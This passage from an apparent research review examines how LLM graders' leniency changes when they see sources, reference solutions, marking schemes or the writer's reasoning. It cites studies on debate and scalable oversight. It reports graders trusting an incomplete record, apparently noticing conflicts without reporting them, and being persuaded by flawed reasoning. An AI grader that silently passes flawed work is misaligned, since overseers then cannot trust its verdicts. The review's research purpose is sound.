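The grader can also judge answers against its own. Without the source, it flagged 20% of HaluEval's correct answers when it saw only the answers, and 54% when it also saw the questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that seeing the question led the grader to generate its own answer and use that as the standard. The prompts also differed in wording, which may explain part of the difference.

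### How much of the source does a grader need?

A grader can do almost as well with a small, relevant part of the source as with all of it. For 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the grader only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. It found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When the researchers gave the grader everything except those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled.

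In another test, they hid the right passages among ten irrelevant documents, and the share of errors the grader found fell by only 5 points. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the grader to cite one for each complaint cut false alarms further, from 3.36 to 2.88, and the grader still found almost as many errors.

This helps with grounding because a short extract takes less computation to process than a whole document, but a grader could still fill gaps in the text. For the hospital sentence, the closest sentences in the annual report would be those that give the readmission rates of 12% and 18%, which the summary leaves out. A grader shown those sentences could still supply the missing evidence, unless the extract contained only passages that the summary cited.

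Judging whether a source supports a claim may not require a large language model. Kumar and colleagues built a grader from a much smaller model that only checks whether one statement follows from another. It compared each claim in an answer with the source and combined the results. On RAGTruth, it found 92.7% of the errors, against 91.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But when summaries paraphrased their source, it wrongly flagged 92% of the correct ones. Such a model has little background knowledge to fill gaps with, but it also can't recognise support that is worded differently.

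### A record that leaves something out

The clearest case of added context making graders more lenient comes from a study of outdated documents. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) used the technical documents that define how the internet works. Newer documents regularly replace older ones, and a public index lists the replacements. The researchers asked which document specified a given technology on a given date, and wrote answers citing a document that a newer one had already replaced by that date. Graders had to spot the mistake.

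In every condition, the graders saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, with almost all direct mentions of the replacement removed. They could often still work out that the newer document had replaced the older one. In some conditions they also saw a line from a record of replacements, and when that record was correct, they caught nearly every mistake. The researchers then removed half of the 48 replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 outdated documents as still in force.

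The table gives the number of mistakes caught among those 24.

| Grader | Documents only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | "In force", labelled as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
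| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every grader missed more mistakes when it had the incomplete record. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed one mistake without the record and 23 with it, an increase of 92 percentage points. With the "in force" record, no grader caught a mistake that it had missed without the record. The same thing happened when Shah and colleagues removed a different random half of the replacements, though the two halves overlapped. Even with the wording "no replacement recorded", which was true, the graders didn't go back to catching the mistakes.

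When warned that the record was incomplete, three graders again caught most of the wrong answers that the record had led them to miss, but false alarms also returned. Shah and colleagues included 48 correct answers that cited a document which a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of these when it had only the documents, none when it also had the incomplete record, and 8 when the warning was added. Since the record was right about all 48, the warning seems to have made GPT-5.5 set the record aside and go back to comparing the documents, rather than use the record more carefully.

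The graders trusted a record that was wrong or incomplete. This differs from the curse of knowledge, because they didn't overestimate how much a reader could see. But it shows that context can stop a grader from making a check it is able to make. A grader of the hospital summary might similarly find the trial in the annual report and not check whether the summary mentions it.

Some of the graders may have noticed the problem without reporting it. The reply form originally gave them no way to report that the record conflicted with the documents. When Shah and colleagues added one, Gemini 3.1 Pro used it for 14 of the 24 mistakes, but the other graders seldom or never did. So a pass from Gemini, at least, didn't always mean it had missed the conflict. The models that judged software definitions also noted in their explanations that a phrase was missing but accepted the definition anyway.

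### When a generator acts on the complaints

False alarms are more serious when a generator revises its work in response to them. Kumar and colleagues tested this by sending a grader's criticisms back to the model that wrote the answer. A program then checked the revision, so the result didn't depend on another grader's judgment.

For instruction following, the answers had to meet requirements such as a word limit or format. In the stripped condition, the grader saw the answer but not the instructions. For arithmetic it saw the worked solution but not the problem, and for question answering it saw the question but not the source material. The table gives the percentage of requirements met, or of correct answers, before and after one round of revision.

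| Feedback to the generator | Instruction following | Question answering | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Grader without the task or source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Grader with the task or source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Correct verdict from the checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instruction following, feedback from the grader without the instructions was much worse than just telling the generator to revise. The generator fixed about the same number of failures in both cases, 90 and 98, but the grader's feedback also led it to break 331 requirements it had already met, compared with 56 when it was only told to revise. In a smaller set of 300 answers, the share of requirements met fell with each round, from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

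A grader that sees none of the instructions is an extreme case. In a follow-up, the grader saw the user's request but not the requirements on format, length and wording, as might happen if a developer put those requirements in a system prompt. Feedback from this grader still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points.

Giving the grader the task didn't always help either. Gemini 2.5 Flash's feedback on arithmetic was unreliable even when it had the problem, and the solutions got slightly worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded instead, its feedback improved results on all three tasks as long as it had the task or source.

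These results are a reason not to use a context-stripped grader to look for every kind of error, but they don't show that such a grader would do harm if it checked only for missing justification. The grader in this experiment complained about requirements it couldn't see. A grader doesn't need to read an annual report, however, to correctly point out that a summary of it gives no figures, and a generator that still has the report could then add them.

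### How reliable is the main study?

Three employees of a company, Hosho, wrote the main study, and no person checked whether the complaints had been matched to the right errors. A second language model repeated part of the matching. It largely agreed on RAGTruth, but on the news summaries the share of errors it credited the grader with finding was about 20 points lower. The drop was about the same with and without the article, so it casts more doubt on the exact rates than on the difference between them. The LLM-AggreFact results and the revision experiments don't depend on the matching.

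Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions before running the relevant experiments, and tested 81. Only 32 met the thresholds they had set, though 50 went in the predicted direction. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they wrote them. In many of the failed predictions, they had used a theory of control systems to predict the size of effects. Their main predictions about LLM-AggreFact succeeded. These were that graders would do much better with the documents and that a stronger grader wouldn't make up for their absence.

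Most of the experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive model that is no longer among the best. The tests with the article and reference summary used one dataset and one grader, although the researchers ran the reference conditions three times and got nearly identical results. A stronger grader might make better use of a long source or be less easily misled by a reference summary.

### Other comparisons with a source

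ContextualJudgeBench, the test set by Xu and colleagues described earlier, is harder to interpret because its graders always see the source. It contains 2,000 pairs of responses, and a grader chooses the better response in each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The grader gets credit only if it is right both times, so guessing would score 25%. The best model tested, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%.

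Some of the pairs test omissions. For part of the question-answering set, a language model made the worse response by removing some information from a good response and expanding on the rest, which kept the length similar. Other pairs came from human ratings. On these question-answering pairs, o1 chose the more complete response both times in 48.4% of cases, compared with 63.7% for summaries. Having the source doesn't guarantee that a grader will notice what a response leaves out, though the omitted information was useful and not necessarily evidence for a claim.

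Graders also sometimes chose the right response for the wrong reason. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o check the explanations of six graders to see whether they had used the intended criterion. Counting a choice as correct only when the grader had used that criterion lowered scores by about 20 points on average. The problem was worst for completeness and conciseness. A grader's preference for a more complete response is therefore weak evidence that it noticed what the other one left out.

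Earlier comparisons come from research on debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and another model or a person decides who is right. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story. Language models were right 48% of the time when they saw only the question and 92.5% of the time when they also saw the whole story. Judges that couldn't see the story, but read a debate between two models that had access to it, were right 76% of the time.

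Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found the same order on a wider range of reading tasks. All four models they tested did best with the article, and all but the weakest did better with a debate than with only the question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, but calls this interpretation tentative because the study didn't vary how much the judges knew.

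Neither comparison measures a leniency gap, because the judges who had the story or article answered the question themselves instead of grading an argument. The debate judges were more like ordinary readers, since they had to rely on the evidence the debaters presented, including quotations that a program had checked against the story.

### Grounding scores can hide missing justification

If the hospital sentence were one of the 1,100 claims in LLM-AggreFact, its correct label would be "supported". A grader without the report might flag the sentence because it gives no figures, which would count as a false alarm. With the report, the grader would pass the sentence and score higher. A grader that had stopped noticing the missing figures would also appear to have improved.

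The fall in false alarms from 43% to 15% could therefore include some of the verdicts that the hypothesis is about. The document raised the pass rate by 28 points for the claims it supported and lowered it by 16 points for the others, so with equal numbers of each, the overall pass rate would rise by 6 points. If none of the claims came with its own evidence, and the same verdicts were treated as judgments of whether the text justified its claims, the grader would be passing more unjustified claims. The model of Camerer and colleagues predicts this pattern, because in it judgments shift towards what the judge knows. But the grader was asked about grounding, so it was right to change its verdicts and the 6 points aren't evidence of bias.

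One result hints that seeing the source might make graders worse at judging the text itself. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 types of error by where a grader would find the evidence for them. Seeing the source raised the share of errors found by an average of 21 percentage points when the evidence was entirely outside the text, as with a false statement about the source, but lowered it by 10 points when the evidence was entirely in the text.

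A grader can find a claim without a justification from the text alone, so the source might distract from it too. But the datasets mostly mark errors such as mistranslations, broken instructions and invented facts, and seeing the source may not affect the detection of missing evidence in the same way. The relationship is also weaker when translations from English into German and Russian are excluded. In those translations, the source lowered the share of errors found by 7 and 11 points. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the original sentence made the grader focus on whether the translation preserved the meaning, in a language it read less well.

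Older models had similar trouble with translations. *Lost in the Source Language* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a grader's scores ranked two translation systems in the same order as human ratings did. Three of the five models did worse when they saw the original sentence as well as the translation. When they also had a reference translation, adding the original made all five do worse. Translation graders have to work across two languages, so the loss may be smaller or absent when the source and the text are in the same language.

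## What changes when the grader has a reference answer or model solution?

Graders of mathematical proofs give lower and more accurate marks when they can see a model solution, which counts against the hypothesis. But when a grader already has a marking scheme, adding the solution makes its marks more generous, as the hypothesis predicts. Other explanations are possible because no one has looked separately at the marks for proofs with missing steps. In one test, giving graders only the correct final answer had almost no effect.

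A model solution is the closest thing in grading to the endings that Fischhoff's students read. It contains the whole argument, including any step that the proof under review leaves out, whereas the hospital's annual report contains the evidence for one claim along with much else.

### Marking proofs with and without a solution

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had three models each write proofs for 145 problems from six competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts with competition experience scored the 435 proofs from 0 to 7, and the scored proofs make up the ProofBench dataset. Six language models then graded the proofs under four conditions: with no extra material, with a reference solution, with a marking scheme, and with both.

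A reference solution and a marking scheme help a grader in different ways. One problem is to prove that a certain polynomial has a non-real root. Its marking scheme awards two points for proving a lemma about polynomials with two consecutive zero coefficients, deducts a point for minor gaps such as never using the fact that two roots differ, and gives no points for only stating a theorem. The reference solution proves the same lemma, but a grader that has only the solution must decide how many points a proof should lose for omitting it.

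The table gives each grader's signed error, the average of its score minus the experts' score. A positive number means the grader scored too high.

| Grader | No extra material | Solution only | Scheme only | Scheme and solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
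| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Without extra material, all six graders were too generous, by about 1 to 2.5 points out of 7. Giving them only the solution made each one less generous, by 0.13 to 0.73 points. This suggests that they didn't mainly use the solution to fill gaps in the proofs, because that should have raised their marks.

Ma and colleagues compared the marks o3 gave with no extra material to those it gave with both the scheme and the solution. On weak proofs, which the experts had scored from 0 to 2, o3 gave about 1.7 points too many without the material and gave lower marks with it. On strong proofs, scored from 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points more with the material than without it. The material therefore helped o3 tell weak proofs from strong ones.

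o3 called one proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points. When it had the scheme and solution, it found that an inequality the proof relied on fails for some values, and gave it 1 point. The researchers read the 20 proofs whose two marks differed most and found that 80% combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental logical error.

The extra material also seems to have made up for mathematics that o3 couldn't do. On problems that o3 had itself failed to solve, it over-scored proofs by 1.4 points without the material. It's hard to judge whether a skipped step is routine or the hardest part of the problem without knowing how the argument should go.

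Graders can badly misjudge weak proofs. The researchers also tested graders on proofs by two small models, and the experts had given about 70% of these proofs a score of 0. With no extra material, GPT-4o's marks were wrong by 3.9 points on average and o3's by 1.8. With both the scheme and the solution, o3's average error fell to 0.5.

### Adding the solution to a marking scheme

The two right-hand columns of the table allow a second comparison, which Ma and colleagues don't discuss in these terms. Graders in both columns have the marking scheme, and the last column adds only the solution. The next table gives the change in signed error between those columns, calculated from the published figures, and the average error, which ignores whether a mark was too high or too low. It also includes two graders that the researchers tested separately.

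| Grader | Change in signed error | Average error, scheme only | Average error, scheme and solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.37 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | +0.47 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.48 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | +0.45 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.31 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | +0.82 | 1.83 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.68 | 1.35 | 1.53 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.01 | 3.19 | 3.21 |

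All six main graders and Qwen3-235B gave higher scores when they also had the solution. Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed, but it was already over-scoring by more than three points. Only o3 became more accurate. The study gives no margins of error for the signed errors, but their standard deviation across five repeat runs of o3 was only 0.02 points, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the change.

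One possible explanation is that the grader uses the solution to fill gaps in the proof. Suppose a proof of the polynomial problem asserts that two consecutive coefficients are zero but leaves out the algebra. A grader with only the scheme looks for the derivation, which is worth two points, and doesn't find it. A grader that also has the solution can see that the derivation takes only a line or two, and may treat the gap as trivial.

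Another explanation is that the solution corrected graders that had been too strict. A scheme lists checkpoints for one approach, and a grader may not recognise that a proof has reached them by different steps. This could explain the results for o3 and GPT-5, which under-scored when they had only the scheme. It explains the results less well for Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, which already over-scored with the scheme and did so more with the solution.

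The instructions may also have contributed to the rise in signed error. When graders had both the scheme and the solution, telling them to follow the scheme strictly instead of allowing for valid alternatives lowered the signed error by about 0.3 points for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 0.37 for o4-mini, nearly as much as the solution had raised it. A prompt that includes a solution has to explain how to use it, and some of the rise could come from that explanation.

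Adding the solution seems to have made the graders more lenient without consistently making them worse at comparing proofs. Ma and colleagues measured how accurately each grader ranked the three proofs of each problem. With the solution added, the rankings improved for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o and got worse for the other three main graders.

The experts who set the correct scores also had the reference solutions and marking schemes. If seeing the solutions led them to forgive missing steps, as the experiments on people suggest it might, their scores were too high, and a grader with the same bias would look accurate. The near-zero signed error for o3 could therefore reflect good grading or a bias that o3 shares with the experts. Experts who marked the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, but this agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias, because both had seen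 the solution. Scores from readers who had only the problem and the proof would be a fairer standard.

Even in the scheme-only condition, graders have an outline of the argument, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the reference solutions. Comparing the two conditions therefore measures the effect of adding the solution's details. Researchers could test whether graders use those details to excuse omissions by deleting steps from complete proofs and comparing the marks for the shortened proofs in the two conditions.

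### Gaps that graders forgive and gaps they punish

Ma and colleagues' best grader, ProofGrader, combines five runs of o3, each given both the marking scheme and the reference solution. It scored 10.8% of proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. The researchers read 50 proofs that it had misgraded in at least two runs, and found that gaps in the proofs were among the causes of both kinds of error.

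One over-scored proof, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, used an elaborate method involving paths but never checked that the paths didn't cross, which the argument required. Another, by DeepSeek-R1, relied on a false claim that a certain quantity is never negative, so the whole proof fails. ProofGrader tended to treat faults of this kind as missing justification and still gave partial credit. It seems to have graded the claim as true but unproven, even though the reference solution can't have contained a proof of a false claim.

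ProofGrader also deducted heavily for some trivial omissions. In a geometry proof by o3, a mislabelled point led it to treat all the later statements about angles and lines as unjustified, although the main approach was valid. In other cases it required justification for very small steps, or deducted points for a false start that was abandoned later in the proof.

ProofGrader always had the solution, so these cases don't show whether the solution caused the mistakes. But they do show that a change in the average score can hide changes in both directions. A solution might keep a grader from penalizing a harmless gap, such as an omitted routine calculation, but also keep it from penalizing a serious one.

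The experiments on people suggested that those who produced a message tend to overrate how clear it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have shown a similar tendency when grading with the scheme and solution. It over-scored its own proofs by 1.42 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.45, and slightly under-scored o3's. But o3 under-scored its own proofs by 0.37 points, so this isn't a general rule.

### Do other studies of proof grading agree?

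Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) also found, in *RefGrader*, that a marking scheme helps more than a solution alone. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade proofs for difficult olympiad problems, which they had marked themselves, and proofs from MathArena, a website that publishes human marks for models' proofs. In one condition, the grader picked the reference solution most similar to the proof and compared the two. In another, it also broke that solution into steps and wrote a marking scheme before grading.

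The table gives the average error on a scale of 0 to 7. The bottom row shows the error a grader would make if it ignored the proofs and gave each one the average human mark for its collection.

| What the grader used | MathArena | Olympiad shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Similar reference solution | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Similar solution and derived scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |
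| The same average mark for every proof | 1.87 | 1.68 |

Without a reference solution or marking scheme, the grader did worse than the constant mark in both collections. It could usually identify a complete proof, but it gave incomplete ones too much credit and almost never scored a proof below 3. The reference solution reduced this problem somewhat, and the scheme reduced it much more. Repeating the single-step grading and averaging the marks didn't consistently improve the results, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

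These results fit the earlier finding that graders notice omissions more reliably when they have a list of what should be present. But Mahdavi and colleagues didn't test a scheme without a solution, so their study can't show whether adding the solution makes a grader that already has a scheme more generous.

A marking scheme doesn't always prevent over-scoring. In *QEDBENCH*, the graders of university-level proofs had marking schemes that experts had revised to match their own standards, and several were still too generous. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 over-scored by 0.18 and Llama 4 Maverick by 0.36. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%.

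The schemes' criteria may be part of the difficulty. One of the two kinds of scheme used in QEDBENCH allows a proof to leave a step implicit if a specialist would find it trivial. To apply that rule, a grader has to estimate what someone else would find obvious, which people misjudge in experiments on the curse of knowledge.

A scheme also helps less if it differs from the one the human markers used. When Ma and colleagues replaced their schemes with new ones that the same model wrote from the same instructions, o3's average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16. Some of a scheme's apparent benefit therefore comes from giving the grader the same scheme as the human markers.

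### When a weak answer resembles the reference

A correct reference can cause mistakes if graders reward resemblance to it. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper from the forecasting study described earlier, tested this with 1,056 pairs of responses to twelve kinds of task, with one response in each pair better than the other. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reference answer for each task, and GPT-4o-mini then altered the worse response to look more like the reference. It could borrow a few terms, a transitional phrase or the reference's framing, but was told not to change the facts or the reasoning.

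The table shows how often four of the six graders preferred the better response, in per cent.

| Grader | Original pairs, no reference | Original pairs, with reference | Altered pairs, no reference | Altered pairs, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2 | 74.0 | 59.7 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3 | 72.9 | 64.3 | 59.8 |
| o4-mini | 73.6 | 76.3 | 64.9 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.5 | 70.6 | 56.7 | 56.5 |

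The reference improved every grader's accuracy on the original pairs and lowered it on the altered ones. DeepSeek-V3 gained 4.74 points on the original pairs and lost 1.66 on the altered ones. It had written the references itself, so the gain can't have come from facts it didn't know. Having an answer already worked out may have been enough to help.

The reference made DeepSeek-V3 easier to mislead, but most of the drop in its accuracy came from the alteration itself. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the worse responses, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 9.5 points without a reference and by 15.9 points with one. The rewriting may also have improved some responses despite the instructions, in which case a grader that preferred them wasn't necessarily wrong. For four of the six graders, the reference lowered accuracy on the altered pairs by at most 1.15 points, or about a dozen pairs, so only the larger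 losses are good evidence that it did harm.

Li and colleagues use "the curse of knowledge" to cover more than the psychological effect. They describe five biases that references, marking criteria or background information can cause. Graders may favour answers that share the reference's style, or penalise valid answers that differ from it, which they call solution fixation. Background information may trigger stereotypes. Graders may also overlook faults that the criteria don't mention, or give similar marks on every criterion. Li and colleagues never ask a grader what a less informed reader could see, so they don't measure the curse of knowledge as Camerer and colleagues defined it. The bias about unmentioned faults is still relevant, because a grader might ignore missing evidence if its criteria don't mention evidence.

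The mathematical test of solution fixation doesn't quite match the definition. The researchers had a model rewrite faulty steps to use the reference's method while keeping the errors where they were, rather than testing whether graders reject a correct solution that uses a different method. A rewrite succeeded if the grader had located an error before the change but not afterwards. This happened in 47% of cases for QwQ-32B and 36% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 11% and 8% for unaltered samples.

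A model solution might hide a fault in much the same way. The grader sees a sound argument and a faulty one that resembles it, and may judge the faulty one sound because of the resemblance. But the published comparison doesn't include graders that saw the rewritten steps without the reference, so the rewriting alone may have made the errors harder to find, as it apparently did with the response pairs.

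### When the grader disagrees with the reference

A grader may also ignore the reference and rely on what it learned in training. Lee and colleagues tested this with 13 graders and four sets of factual questions. They replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told the graders to judge by the reference. For example, they changed the reference for the number of University of California campuses from 10 to 126. A grader that followed its instructions would pass an answer of 126 and reject 10.

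When the reference answers for one set of general questions were replaced with answers drawn at random from other questions, GPT-4o passed only 26.8% of the answers that matched the altered reference. GPT-4.1 passed 50.3% and GPT-5 passed 98.7%. GPT-4o passed 71.2% when the wrong reference was plausible, so its low pass rate with random replacements partly reflects how absurd some of them were. Outside an experiment, an absurd reference would probably be a mistake in the data, and ignoring it might be sensible. But facts change, and a grader that relies on its memory instead of an up-to-date reference will reject correct answers.

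Graders also passed correct answers that matched their own knowledge but contradicted the reference. On science questions with randomly replaced references, Qwen-2.5-72B passed 77% of such answers and GPT-5 passed 8%. In these cases, the grader relied on its own knowledge instead of checking whether the reference supported the answer.

The graders' own beliefs seem to cause the problem, because it almost disappeared when the replacement reference was an answer the grader itself had given. The graders had little trouble comparing an answer with a reference they agreed with.

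Instructions only partly helped the grader set its own knowledge aside, and asking it to reason first didn't reliably help. GPT-4o's accuracy on the general questions was 37.3 points lower with the randomly replaced references than with the originals. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the gap to 22.5 points. Asking it to reason before giving its verdict increased the gap to 40.3 points, though with plausible replacements the same request reduced it from 13.0 to 8.1 points. The researchers read 50 cases where reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had overridden the reference with its own knowledge.

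The effect of a reference can also depend on how the grader was trained. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports that models trained to grade without references did poorly when given one, and that models trained with references did poorly without them. A difference between a grader's results with and without a reference could therefore be due entirely to the format it was trained on.

These results make it harder to compare graders with and without a reference, because a grader that disagrees with the reference may give the same verdict either way. The effect of the reference should be easiest to measure on material the grader couldn't have learned in training.

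### Does a correct final answer hide bad reasoning?

A grader that knows the right answer might also stop checking the reasoning once it sees that a solution reaches that answer. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) uses the term "fallacy oversight" for ignoring logical errors and looking only at whether the result is correct. This would resemble outcome bias in people, who tend to approve of a reckless decision that turned out well. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) describes flawed reasoning with a correct answer as the most critical case for graders. Such cases can arise because developers usually train reasoning models to reach correct answers without directly checking how they get there.

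Graders also tend to accept too much in general. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on graders used in training, reports that a language model checking solutions to competition-style problems accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. In another experiment it covers, a single symbol or a generic opening phrase raised the share of wrong responses accepted to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, but only 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Some specialised graders reject too much instead. One accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. None of these figures separates sound solutions from those that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

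Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, came closer to testing the effect of knowing the answer. They had four models look for faulty steps in solutions, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. They wanted to know whether the answer would improve the models' checking, but the same comparison can show whether it makes the checking less careful. The three groups of 200 items covered redundant steps, invalid steps, and a mixture that included missing conditions.

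Giving graders the answer made almost no difference. Eleven of the 12 comparisons, one for each pairing of model and group, showed no statistically significant change, and the effect in the other was negligible. In the group that included missing conditions, the share of items where a model correctly identified the first error rose by 2 points for o4-mini and 4 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and fell by 3 for GPT-5.4-nano and 1 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. If knowing the answer made graders much more lenient, most of these figures should have fallen.

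This is the nearest match to Fischhoff's design, because the models had the answer in one version of the test and not in the other. However, they may have solved many of the problems without being given the answer, and so had it in both versions. The group also mixed missing conditions with deceptive steps and problems that have several solutions, which could have hidden a small effect on missing conditions alone.

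A final answer also helps a grader fill gaps much less than a worked solution does. In the earlier example of the crates of bottles, a grader that knows the answer is 43 can check the result, but must still work out that 6 × 8 = 48 if the solution leaves that step out. A full reference solution would contain the missing equation. Ling and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the more generous marks that graders gave when they had a solution as well as a marking scheme. The difference may matter most for omissions, which *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found were harder for both people and models to spot than contradictions or invented facts.

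## What changes when the grader sees the writer's reasoning or conversation?

Weak graders pass far more wrong answers when they can see the reasoning behind them. Strong graders often become stricter, but they too passed many more wrong answers when a strong model had written the reasoning. The effect of seeing a whole conversation is less clear. In the main experiment, a model that reviewed a text in the same conversation that produced it found about as many planted errors as a model that saw only the text.

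Reasoning and conversations differ from source documents because they come from the generator. The content of the hospital's annual report doesn't depend on the summary, but the generator's notes contain its arguments for what it wrote. If a grader reads the notes and passes the summary, it may have filled in the missing figures from the notes, as the hypothesis predicts, or it may have been persuaded by those arguments.

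### The same answers with and without the reasoning

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi had models reason through a question and then give a short answer. Ten graders judged whether each answer was correct, once from the question and answer alone and once with the reasoning added. The graders had no source document or reference answer, and they gave their verdicts without reasoning first. They replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so "uncertain" may mean only that the grader had doubts.

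Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, answered 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and got 23.2% right. When it graded these answers in separate calls, it passed 57.8% without seeing the writer's reasoning and 88.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, grading the same answers, passed 43.0% without the reasoning and 18.8% with it.

The published "overconfidence" score is the number of wrong answers the grader passed as a share of all answers, so it depends on how many answers were wrong. The next table shows the share of wrong answers and the share of right answers that each grader passed, calculated from the published figures. The first number in each cell is for grading without the reasoning, and the second is for grading with it.

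| Grader | Wrong answers passed | Right answers passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 0.67 → 0.55 |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 75% → 85% | 0.78 → 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 0.79 → 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 0.81 → 0.74 |

When Sonnet 4.5 saw the writer's reasoning, its plain accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but only because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong. It rejected 44% of the right answers, and its balanced accuracy fell. Of the ten graders, only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved in balanced accuracy.

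On easy maths problems, plain accuracy hides the opposite mistake. Qwen3-8B solved 94% of 500 grade-school problems. Seeing the reasoning raised its accuracy as a grader from 75.2% to 94.6%, yet it went from passing 12 of the 30 wrong answers to passing 26. On harder problems, with 70 right and 70 wrong answers, Qwen3-14B passed 24 of the wrong ones without the reasoning and 61 with it, while GPT-4o passed 1 and then 6. (A further set of factual questions, HotpotQA, gave a similar split between weak graders and GPT-4o. The published pass rates for Sonnet 4.5 on that set duplicate another model's, so they are unusable.)

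The strong graders lost their advantage when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers. It got 46.4% of the Natural Questions right, and all six graders in this test passed more of its answers when they saw its reasoning. GPT-4o passed 17% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 87% with it. Sonnet 4.5 went from 12% to 63%, even though it also rejected more of the right answers. Their balanced accuracies fell from about 0.9 to 0.55 and 0.57, not much better than guessing. Tu, Ni and Bi suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when it leads to a wrong answer, but they didn't test why it misled the graders so often. Newer graders, or graders that reason before giving a verdict, might be misled less often.

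### Four possible explanations

The writer's reasoning or conversation can contain several things that could change the grader's verdict. For the hospital summary, these might include the trial figures, a fluent argument that the programme works, signs that the grader itself wrote the summary, or a note that an earlier reviewer gave the summary 9 out of 10.

| Explanation | What in the context matters | When it makes a grader more lenient |
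|---|---|---|
| Shared knowledge | Evidence that the text leaves out | When the context supports the claim |
| Persuasion | A convincing argument, sound or not | Even when the claim is false |
| Favouring its own output | Signs that the grader wrote the text | Whether or not the text is any good |
| Anchoring | An earlier score or verdict | When the earlier verdict was favourable |

The hypothesis describes only the shared-knowledge mistake, but any of the four could produce a positive leniency gap. They also call for different remedies. For example, removing an old score from the prompt would help with anchoring but wouldn't stop a grader from filling gaps from the notes.

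### Evidence or persuasion?

Wrong answers help separate shared knowledge from persuasion because no real evidence supports them. One question was about the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". Qwen3-8B named Amanda Kessel, but the correct answer is Lisa Stelly. In its reasoning, the model first placed the song on the wrong album, then gave a consistent story about how Kessel came to be in the video. A grader that accepts this answer after reading the story has believed a bad argument rather than used knowledge to fill a gap.

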